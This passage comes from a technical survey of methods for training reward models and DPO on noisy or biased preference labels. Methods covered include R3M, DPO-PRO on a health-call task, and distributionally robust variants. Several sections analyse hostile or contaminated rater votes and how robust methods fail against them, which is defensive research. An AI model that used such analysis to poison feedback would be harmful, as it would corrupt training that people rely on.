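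The factors show only how the bound scales and don't estimate the size of the loss. In the $\sqrt{c}$ case, the full bound also grows with the number of features to the power 1.5. For a single decision with 100 features and 1% contamination, it would be 100 if the remaining constants were all 1. Under the paper's limits on the reward, no two policies could differ by more than 20, so a bound of 100 would guarantee nothing. Mandal and colleagues tested their method only in preliminary simulations of a simple grid world and left language models for future work.

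Trimming also depends on other comparisons to identify a bad label. On the pair where 10% hostile votes reduced A's share from 55% to 49.5%, dropping those votes would restore A's 55%, but dropping the same number of votes for A would leave B with 56%. The second subset is more lopsided, so a reward can fit it better, and trimmed likelihood selects it. On this pair alone, the method would strengthen the false majority. It can do better only if the reward learned from other pairs already favours A.

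### A separate perturbation for every comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, propose a method called R3M, which does not fix the corrupted fraction in advance. It gives each comparison its own perturbation, $\delta_i$, to account for a label that the reward cannot explain. Let $h_i$ be the recorded winner's lead in reward. For $n$ comparisons, R3M chooses the reward and the perturbations to minimise

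$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[-\log\sigma(h_i+\delta_i) + \lambda\,|\delta_i|\Big].$$

Without the penalty $\lambda|\delta_i|$, a large enough perturbation could explain any label, so the labels would not constrain the reward. The penalty applies to the absolute size of each perturbation, so a large enough $\lambda$ makes most of them exactly zero. The budget here is the total size of the perturbations, which the developer sets indirectly by choosing $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

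Training alternates between the perturbations and the reward. For a fixed reward, increasing $\delta_i$ lowers the loss at the rate $1-\sigma(h_i+\delta_i)$ and raises the penalty at the rate $\lambda$. The best perturbation makes these equal, or is zero if the penalty is already larger:

$$\delta_i = \max\big\{\ln(1/\lambda - 1) - h_i,\; 0\big\}.$$

The algorithm then holds the perturbations fixed and takes an ordinary training step on the reward. The method adds negligible computation and also works with DPO.

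R3M limits the influence of surprising labels without removing them. With $\lambda = 0.6$, for example, a label receives a perturbation only if the reward model scores the recorded winner more than 0.41 below the loser. If the winner scores 3 below, $\delta_i$ is 2.59, and training treats the gap as 0.41. The label's gradient on the reward gap then has a magnitude of 0.6, compared with 0.95 in the ordinary fit.

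R3M would not correct for the 10% of hostile votes in the running example. They shift the fitted gap from 0.20 to −0.02, and at that gap the reward model assigns a probability of about one half to a vote for either answer. Neither vote is surprising enough to get a nonzero perturbation at $\lambda = 0.6$, so B stays ahead. R3M is better suited to blatant mistakes than to hostile votes on close calls.

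Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error of the fitted reward, for a finite set of prompts and answers. Up to constants, the bound is

$$\frac{\text{number of corrupted labels}}{n} + \frac{\text{number of prompt-answer combinations}}{n}.$$

The error vanishes as data accumulate if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than $n$, but the first term never shrinks if a constant 10% of contractors click at random. The theorem is also a weak argument for R3M in particular, because the theorem's penalty corresponds to $\lambda = 1$ in the objective above. Since $1-\sigma(h_i+\delta_i)$ is always less than 1, the penalty for any perturbation then exceeds its benefit, and the method reduces to ordinary maximum likelihood with bounded rewards. The case for R3M therefore rests on experiments with smaller $\lambda$.

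In three simulated robot tasks, Bukharin and colleagues generated labels from the true reward and corrupted them in three ways, each at three strengths. The harshest corruption reversed the labels on the pairs with the largest true gaps in reward. Policies trained with R3M earned a higher average return than those from the ordinary fit in 26 of the 27 combinations of task, corruption and strength, though results varied widely between runs. The table gives returns as a share of what training on the true reward achieved.

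| Labels reversed | HalfCheetah, ordinary → R3M | Ant, ordinary → R3M | Hopper, ordinary → R3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.94 → 0.90 | 0.88 → 0.92 | 0.19 → 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.75 → 0.82 | 0.15 → 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 → 0.21 | 0.21 → 0.26 | 0.08 → 0.16 |

R3M usually helped, but once a quarter of the labels were wrong in this way, both methods failed.

Bukharin and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model on Anthropic's assistant data and OpenAI's summary comparisons without adding any errors. An AI judge compared the results with the starting model on 800 prompts per task. R3M raised the win rate from 60% to 64% for dialogue and from 58% to 62% for summaries. The margin of error on each rate is about 3.5 points, so these gains are suggestive. A simpler method trains a model once, uses it to identify and drop doubtful labels, then trains again. It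 did about as well on summaries but required twice the training.

R3M gave a positive perturbation to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the summary data may contain more noise. However, agreement between people was lower for Anthropic's crowdworkers than for OpenAI's summary raters, which suggests that the dialogue data is noisier. The share of perturbed labels depends on $\lambda$ and on how far apart the model's scores are, so it is not an error rate.

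### When bad labels resemble each other

Trimming and R3M both treat a label as suspect when it conflicts with the fitted reward. If a bias is common enough, they can therefore treat correct labels as errors, as can the reliability weights of Luo and colleagues. Contractors could create such a bias by pasting their comparisons into the same chatbot.

Checks based on agreement can make this worse. Suppose 20% of raters use a tool that always picks B, and 55% of the remaining, careful raters prefer A. A tool user would agree with a randomly chosen colleague 56% of the time, compared with 49% for a careful rater. A developer who dismissed the raters with the lowest agreement would therefore remove careful raters before tool users.

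A chatbot may judge better than a bored contractor, but the developer counts its labels as many independent human opinions when they are closer to one opinion repeated. The chatbot may also have the habits that raters are supposed to correct. According to Cox, OpenAI's instructions aimed to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, and a rater who asks a sycophantic chatbot for its verdict could undermine that aim. AI labels would also hide real differences in taste, as the AI judge's verdicts on MultiPref did.

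### Raters under the same strain

Raters can make the same errors without using the same software. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that sustained strain from stressful or distressing work leads raters to favour replies that offer immediate emotional acknowledgment and unconditional validation over replies that move on to practical help. The strain might come from preference prompts about abuse or self-harm, or carry over from other work such as labelling violent content.

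If a fraction $f$ of labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises their chance of choosing the validating reply by $\Delta$, that reply's overall win rate rises by $f\Delta$. With $f = 20\%$ and $\Delta = 15$ percentage points, a win rate of 50% becomes 53%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. Optimisation at $\beta = 4$, the strength used in the sycophancy examples, would multiply the odds of the validating reply by 1.6.

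These values are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured such an effect in preference data. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see disturbing material for long periods. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk found little direct evidence about people who rank chatbot replies. A model's emotional tone isn't good evidence either, because a developer may have made the tone warm on purpose.

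They propose several tests. If they are right, raters' preference for unconditional validation should grow with their exposure to distressing content, but only someone with the developers' private records can check this. Preferences that stayed stable after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions would count against the hypothesis. Their planned pilot study would compare three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3, to test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable. It could not show that raters' distress had caused any difference between the stages.

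### A hundred labels with the information of nine

Shared conditions may also make labels less informative, even if they favour neither answer on average. For $n$ labels with variance $v$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{v}{n}\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big].$$

The term in brackets, called the design effect, is 1 for independent labels. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent labels that would give the same precision. For 100 labels with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is $1 + 99 \times 0.1 = 10.9$, so the effective sample size is about 9. If 55 of the 100 raters choose A, the usual formula gives a margin of error of 10 percentage points, but the real margin is about 32.

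Adding more labels from the same group hardly helps. A thousand labels with this correlation are worth 9.9 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above 10. Recruiting from more groups helps if raters in different groups err independently. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, each giving one label, are worth 48 independent raters. The same 1,000 people in groups of 10 would be worth 526. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters, so the real loss of information could be much smaller or larger.

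Recruiting from more groups does not remove a bias that all of them share. Correlation widens the margin of error, which can hide such a bias. Developers can look for it by having several suppliers label the same pairs. A difference between suppliers would show that working conditions or habits matter, but suppliers whose contractors all rely on the same chatbot would agree with each other and share its errors.

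## A budget on every comparison: preference training for a public-health programme

Trimming limits how many labels may be wrong, and R3M limits the total size of their errors. A developer can instead treat every label as slightly unreliable and limit how far off each one may be. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* with DPO-PRO, a variant of DPO. They tested it on a task from ARMMAN, a non-profit organisation that sends mothers in India automated voice messages about preventive care. Health workers also phone mothers to keep them engaged, but they cannot phone everyone. In the test, there are 210 live calls a week for 2,100 mothers.

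### From an instruction to a phone call

A health worker describes a priority in words, such as "prefer both young and elderly beneficiaries". A language model turns this into a one-line formula that gives each mother points for traits such as age, income and education, and for currently engaging with the programme. A planning algorithm then estimates how much a call to each mother would add to the long-run score, and selects the 210 mothers with the highest estimates. Kim and colleagues call the formula a reward function, but it is separate from the reward in preference training, which scores the formulas themselves.

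Nobody can judge a formula just by reading it, because its quality depends on which mothers it would lead the programme to call. Kim and colleagues therefore expected the preference labels to be noisy.

The labels came from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, because human annotation would have been costly. The researchers had a language model write 20 formulas for each of 190 instructions and drew 50 pairs per instruction, 9,500 in all. For each pair, GPT-4o-mini compared the simulated results of both formulas by age, income and education group and picked the better formula. It judged each pair ten times, and the researchers used the share of picks a formula received as the estimated probability that it was better. The mothers' records are real, but the researchers simulated how mothers respond to calls. The case can test a method for handling doubtful labels, but it provides no evidence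 about how human raters err.

### Where budgets come from

The idea of a budget comes from robust optimisation, a way of making plans that must work even if some of the numbers behind them are wrong. Suppose ten clinics each expect 100 patients a week, give or take 20. A planner who prepares for the worst at every clinic needs room for 1,200 patients. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed limiting how many of the numbers can take their worst value at once. With a limit of three clinics, the planner needs room for 1,060. If each clinic's deviation is spread evenly over its range, the total exceeds 1,060 about 5% of the time when the clinics vary independently, and 35% of the time when one epidemic moves them all together.

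DPO-PRO sets a separate limit on the error in each comparison and allows for every error being at its worst at the same time. It therefore doesn't require the errors to be independent, but each must stay within its limit.

### The worst case for one comparison

Let $q$ be the estimated probability that A is better than B, and let $h$ be A's lead in the reward that DPO implies. If the real probability is $p$, the expected loss is

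$$\ell(p) = -p\log\sigma(h) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-h).$$

DPO-PRO keeps the prompt and both answers fixed and lets only $p$ vary. The limit is a chi-squared divergence, which measures the squared distance between two probabilities relative to the uncertainty of the estimate:

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho, \qquad\text{so } p \text{ can move by at most}\qquad a = \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}.$$

The loss is a straight line in $p$ with slope $-h$. Its highest point is therefore at one end of the allowed range, the end that most contradicts the model's current opinion:

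$$\hat p = \begin{cases} \max\{0,\; q-a\} & \text{if the model favours A,}\\ \min\{1,\; q+a\} & \text{if the model favours B.}\end{cases}$$

Substituting this into the loss gives a simple result. Unless the range runs into 0 or 1,

$$\text{worst-case loss} = \text{ordinary loss} + a\,|h|.$$

Training against the worst case thus amounts to ordinary DPO with a penalty on confident predictions, and the penalty is heaviest where the estimate is close to one half. At each step, the algorithm calculates $\hat p$ from the current model, holds it fixed and updates the model as usual, so the method adds almost no computation.

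Suppose the judge picks A in 70% of its answers and the allowance is 0.10. The real probability could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.80. Ordinary DPO would raise A's lead to $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$, while DPO-PRO stops at $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$, the smallest lead consistent with the range. If the estimate is 0.55 with the same allowance, the range runs from 0.45 to 0.65. Training then lowers A's lead when the model favours A, because the worst case is 0.45, and raises it when the model favours B, because the worst case is 0.65. The lead settles at zero because the range includes probabilities both above and below 0.5.

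The allowance depends on $\rho$ and on the estimate. The next table shows its effect for the values that Kim and colleagues tested.

| $\rho$ | Largest estimate that still counts as a tie | Lead supported by an estimate of 0.70 | Lead supported by an estimate of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 50% | 0.85 | 2.20 |
| 0.008 | 54% | 0.66 | 1.93 |
| 0.03 | 59% | 0.49 | 1.72 |
| 0.1 | 65% | 0.22 | 1.42 |
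| 0.3 | 74% | 0 | 1.02 |

The allowance has the same form as the standard error of a share estimated from $n$ votes, $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$. With ten answers per pair, $\rho = 0.1$ therefore allows a movement of exactly one standard error. This suits a judge whose answers to the same pair vary. But if GPT-4o-mini always treats "young" as meaning "poor", it may choose the wrong formula all ten times. The estimate is then 1, the allowance is zero, and DPO-PRO treats the wrong label as certain.

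In an earlier workshop version of the work, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) point out that DPO-PRO also reduces exactly to ordinary DPO when each pair has a single label, as in most human preference data. They suggest replacing a label of 1 with a slightly lower number. With a label of 0.9 and $\rho = 0.1$, no pair could support a lead above 1.42, but every pair would get the same allowance, whether its answers were easy or hard to compare.

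### Letting the whole dataset move

Other robust versions of DPO set one budget for the whole dataset, which limits how far the distribution of prompts, answers and labels may shift. They train against the worst distribution within that limit, and they differ in how they measure distance.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses total variation, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Its algorithm applies the budget to each small batch of training comparisons. In a batch of ten, every comparison starts with a weight of 0.1. With a radius of 0.2, the adversary can move all the weight from the two comparisons with the lowest losses to the one with the highest loss, tripling its weight.

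Xu, Vemuri and colleagues use two other distances in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). One is KL divergence, and a KL ball also allows only reweighting of the data. Removing the easiest fifth of the data and weighting the rest equally requires a KL radius of $\ln(1/0.8) \approx 0.22$, compared with a total variation radius of 0.2. In practice, they give each comparison a weight proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is its loss and a smaller $\tau$ means a stronger adversary.

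A Wasserstein ball lets the adversary alter the examples themselves, and its radius limits how far they move on average. The changes a given radius allows depend on how the developer measures distance between texts and how much distance a reversed label adds. Xu and colleagues approximate the worst case by adding a penalty on how sharply the loss changes when the input changes slightly.

| Method | What the adversary may change | What the radius limits | What the theory guarantees | Extra computation |
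|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-PRO | The choice probability of each pair | The movement of each probability | The exact worst-case loss for each pair | Almost none |
| Total variation | The weight of each comparison | The share of weight that moves | Training approaches the lowest worst-case loss | A small optimisation problem per batch |
| KL | The weight of each comparison | How uneven the weights become | The fit approaches the robust solution as data accumulate | A reweighting of the losses |
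| Wasserstein | Prompts, answers and labels | The average distance moved | The fit approaches the robust solution as data accumulate | An extra gradient for every example |

The guarantees for the last three methods apply to simplified models built on weighted sums of known features. Xu and colleagues prove that the error of their fitted parameters shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ comparisons, while the rate for ordinary DPO is $n^{-1/2}$. Halving their error bound therefore takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary DPO. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, identify a gap in the proof by Xu and colleagues, where a result for fixed parameters is applied to parameters that depend on the data. They close the gap and, under further conditions, prove the $n^{-1/2}$ rate for both of Xu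 and colleagues' methods.

Neither rate measures how close the fit comes to people's true preferences. The robust solution is the best response to a ball centred on the distribution that produced the recorded labels, so biased labels put the ball in the wrong place. Sahu and Wells's own training method is designed for robustness and learns from differences in reward. Their theory still assumes unbiased labels, because it takes the observed differences to equal the true ones plus noise that averages zero.

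### New prompts and biased labels

Mandal and colleagues want a model to keep working when users' prompts differ from the training prompts. Biased labels are a separate problem. Suppose 80% of the training prompts concern cooking and 20% concern medicine, and raters mistake length for thoroughness on both topics, so that a better but shorter answer wins only 43% of its comparisons. If the mix of topics changes to half and half, the shorter answer still wins 43%. A model trained to withstand any mix of the two topics will prefer the longer answer on both.

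In principle, a ball around the whole dataset also contains distributions with different labels, but an algorithm that only reweights recorded comparisons can't supply a correct label that nobody recorded. If every rater misses the same error in a confident answer, reweighting their comparisons won't reveal it.

Reweighting can even make label errors more harmful, because the adversary gives more weight to comparisons with high losses. With $\tau = 1$, a comparison whose recorded winner the model scores 2 points below the loser counts $e^2 = 7.4$ times as much as one whose winner it scores 2 points above. The extra weight helps if the model disagrees with the label because it handles a rare kind of prompt badly, but if the label is wrong, it increases the error's influence on training.

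Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, address label errors by reversing the direction. Their method, Dr. DPO, searches a KL ball for the most favourable distribution instead of the worst. It minimises

$$-\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\ell/\beta'}\big],$$

which gives each comparison a weight proportional to $e^{-\ell/\beta'}$. With $\beta' = 1$, the label that agrees with the model now counts 7.4 times as much as the one that contradicts it. Although its name refers to distributional robustness, Dr. DPO is closer to trimming and R3M, and it shares their weakness when most of the labels are wrong in the same way.

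DPO-PRO has the opposite limitation. Its budget covers only labels, so it offers no protection if ARMMAN starts serving a region whose health workers have priorities absent from the training instructions.

The results for the larger balls fit these aims. Mandal and colleagues trained reward models on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. A radius of 0.2 raised accuracy on reasoning questions from 67% to 71%, although average accuracy barely changed. Xu and colleagues trained a small model on labels that mostly rewarded expressions of fear, then gradually changed the test to reward anger. Ordinary DPO got worse as the test changed, but both robust versions did not. A classifier supplied the labels and the change was in what the test rewarded, so the experiment is about shifting tastes rather than rater error.

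### Flipped labels on UltraFeedback

Kim and colleagues also tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 60,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. They describe the comparisons as human, but the title of the paper that introduced the dataset includes the phrase "scaled AI feedback". For training, they used choice probabilities from Eurus, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and treated these as the true preferences. They then simulated random errors by mixing each probability with that of the opposite choice, at flip rates of 30% and 60%.

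They trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, with each method. The win rate below is how often GPT-4o-mini chose the trained model's answer over the dataset's preferred answer. The score is the average reward from Eurus.

| Method | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 30% | Win rate, 60% | Score, no flips | Score, 30% | Score, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% | 877 | 729 | 400 |
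| Dr. DPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% | 898 | 754 | 419 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.008$ | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% | 924 | 713 | 447 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.03$ | 41.7% | 33.3% | 29.0% | 913 | 695 | 500 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.1$ | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% | 781 | 656 | 499 |

At a flip rate of 30%, every version of DPO-PRO did worse than both rivals on both measures. Random flips weaken preferences, and a budget for unknown errors can only weaken them further, which helps explain the result. At this rate, flips move a true probability of 0.90 to 0.66, and DPO-PRO with $\rho = 0.1$ then moves it to 0.51. The correction for known flips would have moved it back towards 0.90.

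DPO-PRO outperformed the other methods at a flip rate of 60%, but at that rate most labels are wrong. Even if everyone prefers the same answer, it wins only 40% of the recorded comparisons. Every estimated preference then lies between 40% and 60%, so DPO-PRO treats every pair as a tie when $\rho = 0.1$, and most or all of them when $\rho = 0.03$. These two versions score almost the same, as we would expect if neither had changed much from the starting model. They apparently did well by ignoring misleading labels, without learning which answers were better.

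Dr. DPO had the highest win rate at 0% and 30% and the lowest at 60%, which fits a method that gives more weight to labels that match the model's predictions. However, the formula for this baseline in the appendix of the workshop version has the opposite sign, which would give more weight to high-loss labels. It is therefore unclear which of the two methods the comparison tested.

### Results for the health calls

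The health-call test used the same small model and compared training with no added label flips to training with 30% of labels flipped. Kim and colleagues scored the resulting call plans with formulas that people had written for an earlier study. Those formulas were the only human judgment of quality in the test. They also used GPT-4o-mini to judge how often a plan was better than one based on the preferred formula in the data.

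| Method | Score, no added flips | Score, 30% | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5,465 | 5,707 | 15.4% | 13.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 5,480 | 5,675 | 15.9% | 12.1% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.008$ | 5,531 | 5,833 | 14.2% | 14.9% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.03$ | 5,558 | 5,791 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.1$ | 5,678 | 5,808 | 17.7% | 14.4% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.3$ | 5,797 | 5,905 | 15.7% | 17.8% |

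DPO-PRO scored higher than DPO and Dr. DPO in every comparison, by up to 6%. The win rates are less consistent, and the published tables don't include margins of error.

Flipping some of the labels raised every method's score. Ordinary DPO gained 242 points when 30% of its labels were flipped, slightly more than it would have gained from switching to DPO-PRO with $\rho = 0.1$. Kim and colleagues suggest that the AI judge's labels were already very noisy, and that the flips kept the model from fitting that noise. If so, part of DPO-PRO's advantage may come from making training less confident in general. Comparing it with conservative DPO, which also limits confidence but ignores how divided the judge was, would help show how large that part is.

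The workshop version used a larger model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and got different results. Without added flips, ordinary DPO won 55% of its comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35%. With 30% flips, DPO won 45% and DPO-PRO won 64%. Worse labels do not normally raise a model's win rate by 29 points, as happened with DPO-PRO, so these results may vary a lot between training runs.

Two examples show DPO-PRO's caution in practice. For the instruction to prefer young and elderly mothers, both methods gave 3 points for age and 2 for having little education, but only DPO added a point for low income. Kim and colleagues regard DPO-PRO's shorter formula as a safer reading of an ambiguous request, though it still rewards low education, which the instruction did not mention. For midday calls, DPO gave most weight to mothers who wanted calls between 10:30 and 12:30, while DPO-PRO chose only the slot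 that began at 12:30.

A system without preference training did better than all of these methods, scoring 6,073 with a win rate of 24.8%. It had Gemini 2.0, a much larger Google model, repeatedly revise its formulas after seeing simulated results. But its running time grows with the number of mothers, while a fine-tuned model takes the same time to write its formula however many there are. The Gemini system also depends on an outside company's model, which is a drawback for an organisation with sensitive health data.

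### Is worst-case training too cautious?

Critics of distributionally robust optimisation object that it prepares for situations that will never arise. An adversary who controls the whole distribution can put weight on very unlikely prompts and answers, and training then neglects the ordinary ones. This can happen quickly as the radius grows. In the total variation results, average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 73% at a radius of 0.2 to 61% at 0.4 and 46% at 1.0.

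Kim and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier methods and propose DPO-PRO instead. They argue that a budget should cover only people's preferences, because developers control the prompts and answers, and uncertainty about these falls as data accumulate, while uncertainty about preferences persists. Their penalty also shrinks as the judge becomes more certain, so the model can still learn strong preferences.

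This is a good argument for the smaller budget, but DPO-PRO can also be too cautious. Suppose 10,000 pairs differ in the same way, and the estimate for each is 0.55. Together they are strong evidence that the judge favours one side. With an allowance of 0.10, the penalty cancels this preference on every pair, and adding more pairs changes nothing. The caution is justified if the judge's preference is a bias. A 56% preference for answers that agree with the user, as in the earlier sycophancy example, would disappear at $\rho = 0.03$ if every pair had that estimate, but so would a genuine preference of the same strength.

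On UltraFeedback without flips, $\rho = 0.1$ lowered the average score by 11% compared with ordinary DPO, while $\rho = 0.008$ raised it by 5%. A small budget may therefore do little harm, but whether a large one is worthwhile depends on whether it is worse for the formula to follow a preference that the judge invented or to ignore a weak preference that the health workers really hold. Either mistake sends some of the 210 calls to the wrong mothers.

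## How large a budget to set, and what it fails to cover

A developer has to decide what kind of budget to set before deciding its size. That decision depends on whether raters make errors independently or share them, whether the errors favour a particular kind of answer, whether the developer knows the direction of the errors, and whether collecting more labels reduces them.

| Kind of error | Shared between raters? | Favours a kind of answer? | Direction known? | Do more labels shrink it? | Suitable treatment |
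|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | No | No | Does not apply | They shrink the scatter, but the gaps stay too small | Flip rate |
| Careless, automated or hostile labels | Sometimes | Sometimes | Seldom | Not the part that leans one way | Contaminated fraction |
| A judge's uncertain verdict on a hard pair | Unclear | Unclear | No | Only the scatter between verdicts | Per-comparison allowance |
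| A bonus for agreement or length | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Explicit correction |
| Mistakes that raters can't see | Yes | Yes, convincing answers | Often | No | Explicit correction, using outside checks |
| Different tastes | Within groups | Yes | It differs between groups | No | A different model of the target |

Knowing an error's direction helps a lot. In the example where raters overrate a long answer and the fitted gap is −0.3, a budget of 0.8 in either direction left the order of the two answers uncertain. A developer who has measured the length bonus as 0.8, give or take 0.2, can subtract it from the long answer's score and put the gap between 0.3 and 0.7.

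Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found something similar in simulations where a program inferred people's goals from their actions. Treating a biased person as merely noisy could give a worse estimate of their goals than ignoring their behaviour. A model that assumed the right type of bias did better than one that assumed only noise, even when it got the strength of the bias wrong.

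### Small errors in the model of the person

A budget limits how far raters may depart from the assumed model, but a developer cares about how wrong the reward can be within that limit. The main theorems on this question come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations (a person's actions in some task) rather than comparisons.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that if actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, a tiny error in the model of a person can produce a large error in the inferred reward. They start with any assumed model and any set of observed actions, from which the model infers a reward parameter $\tilde\theta$. They choose a distant parameter $\theta^*$ to be the true one and construct a person who behaves exactly as the model predicts under every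 parameter except $\theta^*$. Under $\theta^*$, this person's probability density has a tall spike in a very narrow interval around each observed action. The true model of the person would therefore infer $\theta^*$ from the data, while the assumed model still infers $\tilde\theta$.

The KL divergence between the person and the model shrinks with the total width of the intervals, so narrow enough intervals make it arbitrarily small. According to the theorem, the squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two parameters. If $\tilde\theta$ is in the middle of its range, the construction guarantees only a quarter of that squared distance, but this is still a large error.

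In Hong and colleagues' example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter near 0 means the person prefers low numbers. The person's true parameter is near 0, but they overvalue a tiny region around 1 by a factor of a billion. The analyst sees a single action, 1, and wrongly infers a parameter near 1. If the region is $10^{-12}$ wide, it attracts less than 0.1% of the person's choices, and the KL divergence is below 0.02. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the actions the analyst happened to observe.

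They also prove a reassuring result for models that are strongly log-concave. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards at a rate of at least $c$. In that case,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{model})\big].$$

The squared error is at most proportional to the divergence, so reducing the divergence to a quarter halves the upper bound on the error. The condition rules out actions whose appeal falls and then rises again as a parameter increases. Some ordinary tasks violate it. In a small navigation problem that Hong and colleagues describe, going up is the best move when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

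### What carries over to comparisons

One step of the published proof treats actions chosen under the true reward as if the person had chosen them under the inferred one. With unlimited data, a shorter argument avoids this step and also covers comparisons. The average loss is again the entropy of the labels plus the KL divergence from the raters to the model, so moving from $\theta^*$ to the best fit can lower the loss by at most the divergence at $\theta^*$. If the average loss has curvature of at least $c$, a point at distance $d$ from the minimum has a loss at least $cd^2/2$ higher. The distance $d$ from $\theta^*$ to the best fit therefore satisfies $d^2 \le 2D_{KL}/c$, where $D_{KL}$ is the divergence at $\theta^*$.

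The Bradley-Terry loss curves in this way if rewards are bounded weighted sums of features and the compared answers differ in every combination of those features. A neural network's loss may not curve this way as its weights change.

A single comparison has only two possible labels, which leaves no room for a narrow spike. Moving a win rate by 10 percentage points takes a KL divergence of at least 0.02. But a bias can go unnoticed if it affects only a small share of the pairs. Suppose only 1 pair in 1,000 tests whether raters object to a dangerous medical dose. The true reward penalty for the dangerous answer is 2 points, so raters should choose the safe answer 88% of the time, but the dangerous answers are convincing and win 88% of the time instead. Averaged over all the data, the divergence between the raters and the model is only 0.0015, even though the 2-point penalty has become a 2-point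 bonus, an error of 4 points.

The bound allows this error because so few pairs contain the relevant evidence. If the penalty must lie between −2 and 2, $c$ is about 0.0001, and the bound guarantees only that the error is below 5.4. If the compared answers never differed in dose, the labels would contain no information about the penalty, because labels identify only the directions that affect reward differences, as Liu and colleagues explain.

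Hong and colleagues found no such extreme errors in their experiments. They simulated people crossing a grid who could walk to a distant goal or stop at a nearer, less valuable point. Some of these simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping off course, and others cared too much about immediate rewards. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing game, the program inferred the landing pad's position from players who misjudged the engines or were still learning. The researchers also trained a program to imitate ten real players, then mixed its behaviour into the assumed model in growing proportions. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model approached the players' behaviour.

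These tests are encouraging, but they were easy in two ways. Each inferred a single number, so none involved a rarely tested feature. They also mixed in the real behaviour, which moves the model straight towards the truth, whereas a developer who corrects one rater bias may leave others in place.

### When a wrong model does no harm

A reward can be numerically wrong and still lead to the right behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) therefore examines when a reward inferred using a wrong model of the demonstrator has the same best policies as the true reward or, more strictly, ranks all policies in the same order.

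Their results depend on which model the analyst assumes. A model of perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no misspecification. The Boltzmann model, in which people choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes, tolerates some. It identifies the best policies if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. It preserves the full ranking of policies only if the analyst is right about everything except perhaps the noise level.

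A closely similar result holds for comparisons. If raters are noisier than the Bradley-Terry model assumes, so that every reward gap counts for half as much, all the fitted gaps halve but the ranking stays the same. The result about the best policies does not fully carry over, because Skalse and Abate assume that the analyst knows how often a person takes each available action. Preference data contain only some of the possible pairs, in unequal numbers, and with such data even symmetric label flips can cause the wrong answer to rank first.

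*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It measures the distance between two reward functions from 0 to 1, based on which policies they favour. An arbitrarily small mistake about how people discount the future, or about what their actions lead to, can put the inferred reward at least 0.5 away from the true one. These mistakes have no direct counterpart when raters compare single answers, but they might matter when raters judge long tasks by AI agents.

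Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model of behaviour is safe against every small change in what people do. The proof uses rewards close to zero, which a small change can turn into their opposites. They criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring the distance between reward parameters, because rewards with similar parameters can favour very different behaviour.

A nearly even comparison shows how both results can be right. If label bias moves an answer's win rate from 50.5% to 49.5%, its reward lead changes from 0.02 to −0.02. This error of 0.04 would barely affect reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for leaving the starting model. But it reverses the order of the two answers, so a system that always picks the higher-scoring answer will now pick the other one. Which error budget matters therefore depends on how the developer will use the reward.

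### Separating the item, the rater and the occasion

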